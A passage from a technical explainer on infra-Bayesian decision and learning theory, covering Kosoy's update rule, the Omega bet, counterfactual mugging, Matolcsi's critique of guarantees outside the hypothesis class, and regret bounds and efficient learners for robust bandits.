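But if the agent would have received nothing after the other observation, both offsets are zero. The bet is then worth −0.01 under Q, and the agent declines. Its decision therefore depends on a payment it now knows it will not get. As Kosoy acknowledged in the interview, the update depends on the agent's goals and on what it would have done in other circumstances, whereas a Bayesian update depends on neither. This makes affine measures hard to interpret as a state of belief, because two people with the same evidence and initial set would update differently if they wanted different things.

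The update can also be unstable. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* finds in a worked example that outliers have an extreme effect on the agent's updates if the agent cares a lot about outcomes that its earlier observations made unlikely.

The general form of an infra-Bayesian belief, called an infradistribution, is a set of affine measures that satisfies certain conditions. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0. Kosoy prefers an equivalent definition without sets, in which an infradistribution is a rule that assigns a value to every possible payoff. The rule never assigns a lower value to a payoff that is at least as good in every outcome, and it is concave, meaning that an average of two payoffs is worth at least the average of their values. In the blood-group example, backing A against O had a lower expectation of −1/2 and backing O against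 A had one of −1/6, which average −1/3. But a combination of half of each bet pays nothing whatever happens, so it is worth 0. With a single distribution, the value of the combination would always equal the average of the two bets' values.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the maximin rule from axioms in 1989, and Kosoy credits them with publishing an equivalent update rule in 1993. They described beliefs as rankings of actions and did not use affine measures. Kosoy thinks the main new contribution is the combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning, and doubts that the update rule was essential to it. An agent with a plain credal set and enough computing power can choose its whole policy in advance and follow it without updating.

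Some readers objected that an agent that has seen the coin land heads has no reason to defer to its earlier self. Kosoy replied that the same objection applies to Bayes' rule, since nothing forces a Bayesian to respect its earlier prior either. Regret guarantees are stated relative to the prior, so a designer who wants them needs an agent that stays consistent with it. This is a good reason for a designer, but it won't persuade someone who expects the agent to find out that its original set of laws was badly chosen.

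### The bet against Omega

Infra-Bayesians often introduce their theory with a bet that a Bayesian seems unable to refuse. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives a version with two yes-or-no questions, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. An agent called Omega knows the answers, can predict how an opponent will bet, and chooses which question to ask. The opponent can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet gains $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

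Bob is a Bayesian who would answer yes to either question. If he would get at least one of them wrong, Omega asks him such a question.

| Answer to question 1 | Answer to question 2 | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | +1.10 |
| Yes | No | Question 2 | −1 |
| No | Yes | Question 1 | −1 |
| No | No | Either | −1 |

The four rows are equally likely, so Bob is wrong three times in four and expects

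0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475

per round. Any other fixed pair of answers does equally badly. Over 1,000 rounds, Bob will lose about $475. Gelb calls this a Dutch book, meaning a series of bets that look acceptable in advance but together produce a sure loss. In the strict sense a Dutch book loses money in every possible outcome, whereas Bob wins one round in four. His loss becomes practically certain only over many rounds.

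Bob keeps betting because, once he hears the question, he has to give yes some probability p. If he thinks his bet doesn't affect the answer, betting on yes is worth 2.1p − 1 and betting on no is worth 1.1 − 2.1p. These add up to 0.1, so at least one bet is worth 0.05 or more, whatever p is.

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set contains every joint distribution in which the two answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, with no restriction on how Omega chooses the question. For every way of betting on both questions, the set contains a distribution under which she expects to lose 0.475. Betting on only one question doesn't protect her either. If she bets yes on question 1 and declines question 2, Omega can ask question 1 exactly when the answer is no, and she expects to lose 0.5. Declining both is worth 0 under every distribution, so she declines both.

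If a question-setter who knows nothing picks the question at random, Ingrid misses an expected gain of 0.05 per round by not betting. A prior over laws can help. Suppose she gives weight w to a law under which the question is random and the rest to the law that leaves Omega free. For a single round, betting is worth 0.05w − 0.475(1 − w), so she bets if w is above about 0.905. In a repeated game, she could bet for a few dozen rounds to find out how the question is chosen, since she would win about half of them against a random choice and a quarter against Omega. But Omega could let her win at first, so she would have to be ready to stop betting.

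### Private coins and informed opponents

Bob can also avoid the loss by tossing a coin after he hears the question and betting on yes if it lands heads. If Omega cannot foresee the toss, Bob is right half the time whichever question Omega asks, and he expects to gain 0.05 per round, which is better than declining. The bet therefore doesn't show that a player facing a better-informed opponent should always refuse to play.

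Under a Bayesian theory, Bob may toss the coin but has no reason to. If he thinks that yes and no are equally likely whichever question he hears, tossing the coin and always betting on yes are both worth 0.05. As with the guess that Grünwald and Dawid analyzed, every choice is optimal against the least favorable distribution, but only the random one is safe. Under the maximin rule, Ingrid will toss the coin if her law implies that Omega cannot foresee the toss, because only tossing it guarantees her 0.05.

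Appel and Kosoy nevertheless build the theory around policies that do not randomize. They treat a source of random numbers as part of the environment, where it may be biased or another agent may be able to read it. An agent that wants to randomize takes the action "use the random number generator", and the law specifies what Murphy can do to the result. This matters for Bob because his expected gain is small. If Omega foresees the coin in a fraction r of the rounds, Bob's expected gain is 0.05 − 0.525r, which is negative once r exceeds about 0.095.

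Another defense of Bob is that he can treat the offer as evidence, like the reasoner who trades with a better-informed partner. A reader commenting on *Untangling infrabayesianism* argued that this should lead people to decline bets over a range of probabilities. This works well if the other person chooses the side, because a Bayesian offered only a bet on yes can infer that the answer is probably no. But Omega lets Bob choose, and whatever he infers, the calculation with p still recommends one of the two sides. To justify declining, Bob has to think that whichever side he bets on will probably be wrong.

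Bob can believe this if his model lets Omega's choice of question depend on the answers and on his future bet. He then calculates that any fixed way of betting is wrong three times in four, so he declines, as Ingrid does. Gelb objects that this model assumes an odd causal structure, because once Omega has asked the question, the answer seems to depend on Bob's bet. The structure is less odd if Bob considers his whole policy before he hears the question, because a policy that Omega can predict may well influence which question Omega asks.

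### A Bayesian who chooses a whole policy

Updateless decision theory generalizes this way of choosing. Before observing anything, an agent that follows it selects the policy that looks best, and then sticks to that policy. One reader of an introduction to infra-Bayesianism asked why a Bayesian could not simply adopt this theory, and whether infra-Bayesianism had any advantage besides being more beautiful.

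In the 2021 interview, Kosoy said that updateless decision theory had no complete mathematical formulation until infra-Bayesianism provided one for a large class of problems. A standard test is counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay expects to gain $500,000 − $50 = $499,950. But an agent that updates on heads before maximizing its expected money sees only a $100 loss and refuses.

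An infra-Bayesian agent cannot include an exact model of Omega, so it uses a law that lets Omega predict anything. Under this law, the agent receives an infinite reward if a test ever shows the prediction to be false. The agent will never receive this reward, because Omega does not make mistakes. The reward's only purpose is to stop Murphy from choosing a false prediction.

| After heads, the agent | Value if Omega predicted that it would pay | Value if Omega predicted that it would refuse | Lower of the two |
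|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | 500,000 − 50 = 499,950 | Infinite | 499,950 |
| Refuses | Infinite | 0 | 0 |

The offset of 500,000 stores the value of the tails branch, so the agent pays even after seeing heads. Kosoy introduced the infinite reward as an ad hoc device but later found a more natural version, in which a law can assign an empty set of distributions to an event. The event is then impossible under that law, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite.

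This device works only if the agent has some chance of discovering that a prediction is false. Suppose there are two transparent boxes, and the first contains $1,000. Omega puts $1 million in the second only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take that box alone. An agent that plans to do so should get the million. But Murphy can have Omega wrongly predict that the agent would take both, and leave the second box empty. The agent never sees the second box full, so it never discovers the error, and its plan guarantees only the $1,000 in the first box. Planning to take both boxes guarantees the same amount, so the agent has no reason to prefer the plan to take one. A Bayesian who assumes that Omega predicts every policy correctly would plan to take only the second box when it is full, and would get the million.

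Kosoy describes the limit as a condition on the problem, which is that what happens to the agent must not depend on what it would do in a situation with probability zero. A little noise is enough to meet this condition. If the second box is sometimes full whatever Omega predicts, the agent will occasionally expose a false prediction, so Murphy has to avoid all false predictions. The agent can also add noise to its own actions, though Kosoy finds that solution slightly hacky.

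One reply to the reader's question was that the main advantage concerns realizability. A Bayesian who chooses a whole policy still needs a distribution over Omega's responses to each policy. For the two questions, the belief "I will be wrong three times in four" is enough. In a longer game against an opponent more complex than the Bayesian, such a distribution may be impossible to write down, and a wrong one provides no guarantee. Ingrid's law gives only the odds of the answers, and it holds whether Omega predicts her perfectly, badly or not at all.

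## How infra-Bayesian learners fare outside their hypothesis class

Ingrid's law protects her because it is true of Omega. A real agent can rely only on the laws in its hypothesis class, which will leave much of what happens to it unexplained. In early 2023 David Matolcsi, then on a research fellowship with Kosoy as mentor, compared the classical and infra-Bayesian theories in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. For each theory, Matolcsi asked what low regret against every hypothesis in a class implies about the learner's performance in environments outside it.

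### Learnability and traps

Both theories use a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The loss in round t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, so the total loss is a weighted average over rounds. The agent's effective lifetime is about 1/(1 − γ) rounds, or 10,000 rounds for γ = 0.9999. A class of environments or laws is learnable if we can choose a policy for each γ so that the regret against every member of the class goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

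Some classes are not learnable because they contain traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences. Suppose that in one environment, choosing X in the first round leads to a loss of 0 forever and choosing Y leads to a loss of 1 forever. In a second environment, the losses are swapped. An agent that chooses X with probability q has a regret of 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second, so its regret is at least 1/2 in one of them, however patient it is. A single environment also counts as a law, so the example applies to both theories. The real world has many traps, and neither theory explains well what an agent should do about them.

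Many classes without traps are learnable, such as the class of environments with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. Kosoy proved the same for laws, provided the agent can do this whatever Murphy does. An agent that minimizes its average regret under a prior learns any learnable countable class if the prior gives every hypothesis positive weight. For instance, its regret against a hypothesis with weight 0.01 is at most 100 times the average.

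Matolcsi gives a short proof that every class of robust bandits is learnable. Suppose the agent loses 1 when it sees observation 1 and nothing when it sees observation 2 or 3. Under one law, action X produces observation 1 with a probability between 0.17 and 0.31, and action Y makes observations 2 and 3 equally likely. The worst-case loss per round is 0.31 for X and 1 for Y, because Murphy can satisfy the law for Y by giving observations 2 and 3 zero probability each, which makes observation 1 certain.

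The agent can get its loss down to 0.31 without knowing the law. It plays the action with the lowest average loss so far, and it tries the others at a rate that falls toward zero without ever reaching it. Suppose Murphy tries to mislead the agent by giving Y a loss of 0 for 1,000 rounds and a loss of 1 in every round after that. If X has averaged 0.31, the agent gives up on Y after 450 losses. Its average loss over those 1,450 rounds is 0.31, so the deception has not made it do worse than X's average.

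This rule resembles follow the leader, which did badly against an adversary, but the rule works here because the agent only has to match the loss that the best action guarantees under the law.

### A failure hidden in an orderly sequence

Suppose that action X has a loss of 0, Y has a loss of 1, and the agent's actions have no effect on what it observes. The agent should always play X. A classical agent whose hypotheses are all bandits might instead play Y as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and switch to X forever once the pattern breaks. In any bandit environment the pattern breaks early, so this policy plays Y at most about 2.2 times on average. Its regret is therefore close to zero for every hypothesis in the class. But if the observations in the real environment do alternate, the agent plays Y for its whole life.

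A little noise in the environment doesn't help. The policy could play Y whenever, after n rounds, the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most √n and at most √n observations repeat the previous one. After 10,000 rounds, this allows up to 100 repeats, whereas a fair coin would produce about 5,000.

Adding alternating environments to the class removes this failure, but another can take its place. It can arise with the sequence that has a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by any square larger than 1) and a 0 at the others, such as 4, 8, 9 and 12. No machine with finitely many states is likely to produce this sequence for long, so an agent that considers only such machines can still have a policy that plays Y whenever it sees the sequence. A particular random string would be just as improbable under the agent's hypotheses, but the agent is unlikely ever to meet it, whereas a mathematically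 simple sequence might well occur.

Matolcsi concedes that the example is contrived, since there is no obvious reason a learner would acquire this flaw. The example shows only that a learner with low regret inside its hypothesis class is not guaranteed to perform well outside it.

### How partial laws limit the damage

Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent also loses 10 each time it observes a 1, so Murphy has a reason to prefer some observations to others. If each law only limits the probability of a 1, and the limit is the same for both actions, the policy that fails on alternating sequences still has low regret. When the limit is 0.99 or less, the alternation soon breaks. When it is higher, Murphy can inflict a loss of at least 9.9 per round by showing 1s as often as possible. That is more than the agent would lose per round on an alternating sequence, which is 6 (5 from the observations and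 1 from playing Y), so Murphy has no reason to exploit the flaw.

The agent can have laws that describe part of the square-free sequence. One such law requires a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9, which is a third of all positions, and leaves the rest to Murphy. An agent that always plays X loses at most 6.67 per round under this law, when Murphy puts a 1 at all the remaining positions. In the square-free sequence, the share of 1s is 6/π², or 0.608, so an agent that always responds to it with Y loses 6.08 + 1 = 7.08 per round. Murphy would exploit this flaw, giving the policy a regret of at least 0.41 per round against the law, so an agent that has learned the law cannot have that policy.

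For each law, the same calculation gives the largest share of rounds in which the agent could play Y on the square-free sequence without exceeding the loss that the law guarantees.

| Positions that the law fixes at 0 | Guaranteed limit on loss per round | Loss from always playing Y on the square-free sequence | Largest share of rounds with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7.08 | 100% |
| Multiples of 4 | 7.50 | 7.08 | 100% |
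| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 6.67 | 7.08 | 59% |
| Multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 6.40 | 7.08 | 32% |
| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 or 49 | 6.27 | 7.08 | 19% |

The law about 4 and 9 rules out the complete failure but would still allow the agent to play Y more than half the time. Finer laws reduce this share, and a sufficiently patient agent that learns all of them will almost never play Y. But the laws quickly become large. The pattern of fixed positions repeats every 36 places for the multiples of 4 or 9, every 900 places when 25 is added, and every 44,100 when 49 is added too.

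These guarantees limit the agent's total loss but don't specify how it must stay within that limit. In *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism*, the agent has to guess each bit of the square-free sequence, and one of its laws is that every fourth bit is 0. The agent is guaranteed to get at least a quarter of the bits right. A classical agent that considers only finite-state machines has no such guarantee and might get every bit wrong. But the infra-Bayesian agent could meet its guarantee by always guessing 1, which is right for 61 percent of the bits but wrong for every fourth one.

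Matolcsi would have preferred a proof that the agent learns the fourth bits themselves, as the forecasters for incomplete models do. Kosoy replied that what matters is how well the agent achieves its goals overall, and that a wrong guess on one bit might make other bits easier to guess.

### Messages that promise a reward

A Bayes-optimal policy, which minimizes expected loss under a prior, is harder to mislead than a policy that merely has low regret. Suppose observations are independent of the agent's actions under every hypothesis, and at least one hypothesis assigns positive probability to every finite sequence. A Bayes-optimal agent then never plays Y, because replacing Y with X after any history would lower its expected loss. But the argument fails if some hypotheses allow actions to affect later observations, since playing Y might then reduce future loss.

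Matolcsi describes an environment that takes advantage of this. The observations spell out a promise in Morse code that if the agent plays Y until round 1,000, it will see only 0s for the next 1,000 rounds. The agent complies, but the promised run of 0s never comes. A new message makes the same promise about round 10,000, and so on. Suppose the agent's prior gives fairly high weight to hypotheses in which one of these promises is true, and all its other hypotheses make such messages very improbable. Each broken promise refutes one hypothesis, but the next message makes another one likely.

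Playing Y in round t loses the agent 1 and, with a probability of at least 1/2, saves it 10 around round 10t. This seems worthwhile as long as γ^(9t) is above 1/5, which holds until t is about 0.18/(1 − γ). With an effective lifetime of 10,000 rounds, the agent plays Y for about 1,800 rounds. A more patient agent plays Y for proportionally longer, so the regret against always playing X stays near 0.16 instead of going to zero. There is no trap, because every promised effect is temporary.

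The same messages can mislead an infra-Bayes-optimal agent, which minimizes its average worst-case loss under a prior over laws. If Murphy were free to choose the observations, he would show 1s instead of spelling out messages. The agent therefore concludes that some law requires the messages. If every such law with much prior weight also requires Murphy to keep the promises, the agent plays Y.

A prior that favors simple laws might solve this problem, because a law that requires only the messages is simpler than one that also requires the promises to be true. But a simplicity prior might also solve the classical version, and Matolcsi considers the two problems very similar. So this case gives little reason to prefer laws to environments.

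### Unexplained good fortune

In Matolcsi's best-known objection, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, but it has no laws about anything else and expects everything else to go as badly as possible. Rain and a stubbed toe fit that expectation. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. Together these are worth more to it than avoiding a burn, so Murphy would not have allowed them to trick it into touching the stove. The agent has no plan for such an unlikely situation, and it might as well touch the stove.

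The reason is the same one that left the first two rows of the table at 100 percent. A flaw in the policy adds to the agent's regret only if Murphy would choose the history that triggers it. If the agent does better in that history than in the worst case, even after the loss from the flaw, low regret places no limit on what the agent does there. An agent can avoid this if it has a law that explains most of its good fortune, because Murphy might then be allowing the rest in order to trick it. It is unclear which class of laws would explain good events closely enough in general.

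One proposed repair is to add laws of the form "the stove always burns, and everything else gives an average loss of at most c", for many values of c. An agent that believed such a law would not be surprised by moderately good weather. But the averaging period is hard to specify. A law might require at least 35 good observations in every 100 rounds, but an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad observations would violate every law with a fixed period.

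The law could instead limit the discounted loss over the agent's whole life. But it would then have to mention γ, and the definition of learnability requires the laws to stay the same as γ approaches 1. Matolcsi shows why with a law under which the stove burns the agent 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and from then on turns things to gold. An agent with an effective lifetime of 10,000 rounds would have to burn itself 5,000 times to test this law. If the law is false, the agent wastes half its life on the test. If the law is true and the agent never tests it, the agent misses out on the gold. A law with a fixed number of burns avoids this problem, because testing it takes up only a small part of a patient enough agent's life.

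### Kosoy's replies

Kosoy replied that an agent might touch the stove to explore, as any learner must, and that early chemists playing with chemicals may also have looked foolish. Matolcsi answered that this agent has already been burned many times, and that it is odd for a change in the weather to remove the guarantee that it won't touch the stove.

Kosoy then agreed that low regret does not rule out touching the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm would not do it. Such an algorithm would repeatedly pick a law that fits the observations so far and follow the best policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible law made that worthwhile. This is reasonable, but the reassurance comes from the algorithm and not from the regret guarantee. A defender of the classical theory can offer the same reassurance about the square-free sequence, since no natural algorithm is likely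 to have that flaw either.

Kosoy also looked for a stricter requirement that would rule out such behavior. Suppose observation p adds no loss and q adds a loss of 1, while action a adds no loss and b adds 0.1. If the agent's law allows anything, Murphy will always show q. The policy "play a, but play b after seeing p" then has the same worst-case loss as always playing a, because p never appears. But it does worse than always playing a if a little noise sometimes produces p. Kosoy therefore suggested that the agent should converge to the limit of the best policies as the noise shrinks to zero.

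Kosoy soon withdrew this proposal. Several laws can be true of the same environment, and in general no policy is best for all of them. Under a more specific law, playing b might cause p to appear instead of q, which would make the odd policy sensible. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior can never be sure that touching the stove has no benefits, so it may have to keep testing the stove occasionally.

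### Weak guarantees and the laws they need

Matolcsi concluded that infra-Bayesian guarantees are currently weak but better than classical ones. The guarantees probably need a very broad class of very detailed laws to be useful. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could say much about which classes are both detailed enough and small enough for a real agent. The sizes of the laws about the square-free sequence support this doubt, though they come from one artificial example.

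Kosoy was more optimistic and thought it natural to assume that some prior is both rich and tractable, though the arguments for this do not identify its hypothesis class. A version of Solomonoff's prior with limited computation almost qualifies, and deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well in many different domains. Agents might also represent hypotheses symbolically, which would let them consider more.

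In the discussion of *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism*, Matolcsi also complained that most of the theory's results, including those about bandits, mattered only within the theory. Kosoy replied that these results may be necessary steps toward stronger regret bounds, and that if an algorithm satisfied a strong enough bound, this would be substantial evidence that it was close to artificial general intelligence.

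Kosoy has since proved explicit regret bounds for robust bandits, in the master's thesis presented in *Linear infra-Bayesian bandits* and in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025). Kosoy describes the thesis as using a toy model to test whether infra-Bayesian learning needs an infeasible amount of data, and reports that it does not. But these bounds apply to an agent whose hypothesis class already contains a useful true law, so they don't answer Matolcsi's question about the choice of class.

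## Regret, computation and a first working agent for robust bandits, 2024 to 2026

Nobody has yet shown which laws a learner's hypothesis class should contain. But if the class contains a useful true law, we can ask how quickly the learner will benefit from it and how much computation that takes. Most answers so far concern robust bandits, where a law allows the same set of distributions for an arm in every round, whatever has happened before.

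### The game and its regret

At the start of the game, the adversary picks a true hypothesis from a class that the learner knows. This hypothesis gives every arm x a credal set h(x). In each round the learner picks an arm, the adversary picks any distribution from that arm's credal set, and the learner sees an outcome y from that distribution. A known function r(x, y) then gives the reward. The worst-case value of an arm is

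v(x) = min over P in h(x) of E_P[r(x, y)],

and the learner's regret over T rounds is

T · (max over x of v(x)) − expected total reward.

The learner therefore competes with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do.

Suppose that under the true hypothesis, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst-case values are 0.3 and 0.4, so the learner has to average 0.4 per round. If arm 1 averages 0.7 over 1,000 rounds and arm 2 averages 0.4, a learner that always pulls arm 2 earns about 400. It has zero regret against the worst-case value but a regret of 300 against the best arm in hindsight.

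Matching the worst-case value is never harder than matching the best arm in hindsight. The arm with the highest worst-case value earns at least that value on average in every round, so the best arm in hindsight earns at least as much overall. Any bound on regret against the best arm in hindsight therefore also bounds regret against the worst-case value. This includes the bound for EXP3, which doesn't use the hypotheses.

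The weaker comparison matters when there are too many arms to try. Suppose a dial has infinitely many settings, and the adversary picks one at random to give a reward of 1 while all the others give 0.5. The learner will almost certainly never find that setting, so its regret in hindsight over T rounds is T/2. But if the true hypothesis guarantees only that every setting gives at least 0.5, the learner has no regret under the weaker comparison, whichever setting it chooses.

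### Linear hypotheses

Kosoy's 2024 thesis, which introduced these bandits, gives the example of a learner that controls a city's traffic lights. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads from the same area to a cinema, and a third crosses both. The residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips but divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, perhaps in response to the lights. Each day the learner sets the lights and then sees how many people used each road.

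Suppose there are 600 leisure trips and 300 trips on the crossing road, each light cycle lasts 60 seconds, and each light must be red for 10 to 50 seconds per cycle. The table shows the total waiting time in seconds for two settings.

| Red time on the beach road | Red time on the cinema road | Wait if everyone goes to the beach | Wait if everyone goes to the cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
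| 20 | 50 | 6,250 | 16,750 |

The first setting has the best worst case. A learner that doesn't know the two totals has to find such a setting by watching the traffic. Ordinary bandit methods for infinitely many arms assume that the reward depends on the arm in some regular way. That assumption fails here, because many drivers may change their plans at once when a red light lasts longer than a certain time. Kosoy assumes only that the credal set depends on the arm in a regular way.

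In the thesis, each hypothesis imposes linear equations on the average outcome, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average 600". Kosoy's algorithm keeps a confidence set of hypotheses and picks the one with the highest worst-case reward. It then pulls that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome would rule out a substantial part of the confidence set. As with UCRL2's optimism, the learner either earns at least the true hypothesis's worst-case reward or gets outcomes that let it shrink the set.

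Ignoring logarithms, the regret is at most of order

Z² · W^(5/6) · (R/S) · √T,

where Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and W is the number of independent equations. The number of arms does not appear. R measures how large the hypotheses are in a norm suited to the problem, and Kosoy proves that some dependence on it is unavoidable.

S measures the angle at which the allowed averages meet the boundary of the possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are points in a disk of radius 1, the reward is the horizontal coordinate, and the hypothesis fixes the average height. At a height of 0.5, the adversary can push the average reward down to −0.866. If the learner overestimates the height by 0.009, its estimate of this minimum is off by only 0.005. Near the top of the disk, where this angle is smaller, the same error at a height of 0.990 changes the estimated minimum from −0.141 to −0.045.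 Because small errors have larger effects when S is small, regret grows as S shrinks.

Kosoy uses this to show why the hypotheses need to be equations. In one family of examples, S shrinks toward zero and the equations turn into inequalities. The regret then grows at least like T^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the space containing the arms. With 21 dimensions, the exponent is 0.9. Requiring equations is awkward because "this arm yields at least 0.5" is a natural thing to know about an arm. Kosoy reports that classes of such inequalities often have poor regret bounds, though EXP3 still handles them if there are only a few arms.

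Regret can also grow logarithmically in T, much more slowly than √T, if there is a positive gap. This means that whenever an over-optimistic hypothesis would lead the learner to a bad arm, its predictions for that arm are wrong by at least a fixed amount. The logarithmic bound applies to some repeated zero-sum games with unknown payoffs, but its coefficient grows as the 17/3 power of the number of pairs of moves. If each player has ten moves and the gap is 1, the bound falls below EXP3's only after about 10^25 rounds, ignoring constants.

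### Which robust problems are learnable

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) dropped the linearity assumption and asked which classes of hypotheses allow a learner to keep its regret to the order of T^p for some p below 1. Their answer depends on how much the learner can lose under a hypothesis that its data cannot rule out.

Suppose the learner has an estimated outcome distribution for each arm and a plan for how often to pull each one. A hypothesis is hard to rule out if, for the arms in the plan, the estimated distributions lie within a small distance ε of the hypothesis's credal sets. The learner's reward should therefore already be close to the reward guaranteed under that hypothesis. The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient measures how far the learner may fall short of this guarantee under the best plan. It also counts hypotheses somewhat further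 away, but with less weight.

The class is learnable at a power-law rate if this coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the learner can estimate the outcomes well enough. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no learner achieves such a rate. The theory is less precise about the rate itself. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the upper bound on regret grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound like T^(1/2), ignoring the regret that estimation adds.

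For a finite class of hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy get the estimates from a betting market like those behind logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that makes money if the hypothesis is true and the estimates stray from its credal sets. The error is measured by the Hellinger distance, which lies between 0 and 1. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total squared error relative to any true hypothesis is at most 12.2 with 99 percent probability, however many rounds the game lasts. A Bayesian mixture of ordinary hypotheses has a similar bound.

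An estimate can be accurate in this sense and still be too high. Suppose an arm's reward is 0.8, a true hypothesis puts it at 0.7 or more, and the market's estimate stays at 0.9. The estimate is consistent with the hypothesis, but the learner earns less than it expects. The market therefore includes a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the estimated rewards are too high. This limits the total overestimate to about 470 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.047 per round, again with 99 percent probability.

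Several hypotheses can be true at once, for example "this arm yields at least 0.5" and "this arm yields at least 0.7". A learner with low regret against the whole class has to earn about as much as the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees. It can therefore take advantage of a favorable environment if some hypothesis in the class describes what makes that environment favorable.

For linear robust bandits, Appel and Kosoy improved the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space from Z² to Z, which matches ordinary linear bandits. They also obtained a bound for robust MDPs, where nature chooses the next state and reward from an unknown set. If the learner plays T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, the regret is at most of order

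H · √(S³AT),

ignoring logarithms. The bound assumes that, under at least one behavior the model allows, the expected total reward from any point in an episode is at most 1. An earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). With ten states and ten actions, the new one is lower only after about 100 million episodes, ignoring constants and adjusting for the earlier paper's larger rewards.

In robust MDPs, regret depends critically on what the learner is compared with. Suppose nature secretly sets the combination of the 30-step lock discussed earlier. The best policy in hindsight opens the lock in every episode, but the learner is unlikely to find that policy in any reasonable time. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier theorem that regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The worst-case value is zero in this example, so a learner compared with that value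 has no regret. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they left open whether a fast one could also achieve regret of order √T.

### A learner that runs in polynomial time

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for a special case of linear robust bandits. The arms fill one ball, the outcomes fill another, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations in the arm and the average outcome, and S must stay above a known limit. The learner's running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds, and its regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on that rate, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits as a special case.

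The simpler algorithm, presented first, has a regret of order T^(2/3). It combines each arm x and outcome y into one vector, w = (1, x, y). Under a linear hypothesis, the vectors for all the allowed average outcomes lie in one flat subspace, which the learner doesn't know. Without noise, each observation outside the part of the subspace the learner already knew would reveal a new direction. Because observations are noisy, none establishes a direction for certain, so the learner keeps an ellipsoid of vectors it considers possible and enlarges it as evidence comes in.

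A matrix V describes the ellipsoid, which contains w if wᵀV⁻¹w is at most 1. It starts as a small ball of radius 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds in a block. In each block, the learner does the following:

1. For every arm, it considers an average outcome possible if the combined vector lies in the ellipsoid.
2. If some arm has no possible outcomes, it chooses such an arm. Otherwise, it chooses the arm whose worst possible outcome gives the highest reward.
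3. It pulls the chosen arm n times and averages the outcomes.
4. If the vector w for this average lies outside the ellipsoid, it adds wwᵀ to V, which stretches the ellipsoid to include w. Otherwise, it leaves the ellipsoid unchanged.

The learner is optimistic because it ignores bad outcomes that it has no evidence for. If the adversary never uses some of the freedom that the true hypothesis allows, the learner never discovers the whole subspace, but it doesn't need to.

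If a block leaves the ellipsoid unchanged, its average was among the outcomes that the learner had considered possible. The average reward was therefore at least as high as the learner's worst case for that arm. This worst case falls short of the true hypothesis's promise by at most about 1/√n per round, or √n for the block. A block that enlarges the ellipsoid can cost as much as n, but each enlargement increases the volume by a factor of more than √2, so there can only be about log n of them. The total regret is therefore of order

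n · log n + T/√n,

and choosing n = T^(2/3) roughly balances the two terms. Suppose the arms and outcomes each have one dimension and the game lasts a billion rounds. The learner then plays 1,000 blocks of a million rounds, and at most 132 of them can enlarge the ellipsoid.

The hardest computation is choosing an arm, which involves a maximum over arms of a minimum over outcomes. The minimization is convex, so Kosoy and Pathak use duality to rewrite it as a maximization, which makes the whole problem a single maximization. This problem isn't convex, but it has only nine quadratic constraints however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. Daniel Bienstock showed in 2016 that a computer can solve such problems to any desired accuracy in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed.

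The faster learner uses blocks of varying length. For each arm, it finds the minimum over all outcomes of the reward plus a penalty for fitting the ellipsoid badly, then chooses the arm with the highest minimum. While pulling that arm, it tracks how badly the average outcome so far fits the ellipsoid. Once this misfit, multiplied by the number of pulls, reaches 1, the learner updates the ellipsoid and chooses again. It can therefore abandon a bad choice after a few rounds, whereas the simpler algorithm would have continued for a million. In the same example, it completes at most about 90 blocks. With a penalty of the right size, each block adds regret on the order of √T, and the remaining errors also add up to about √T.

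The authors proved most of the T^(2/3) result themselves. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then improved it to √T, working from their notes.

The bound still depends heavily on the geometry. One of its terms contains the factor (1 + 1/S)², which is 4 when S is 1 and 121 when S is 0.1.

### Small changes that make learning NP-hard

Kosoy and Pathak also show how little this special case can be extended. They count a learner as efficient only if its regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. Otherwise a slow learner could count as efficient by postponing its long calculations for many rounds.

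| Change to the special case | Result |
|---|---|
| The outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball | NP-hard |
| The arms fill a simplex | Efficient, using EXP3 on the corners |
| The arms fill a general polytope, such as a cube | NP-hard |
| The arm can change the coefficients of the outcome in the equations | NP-hard |

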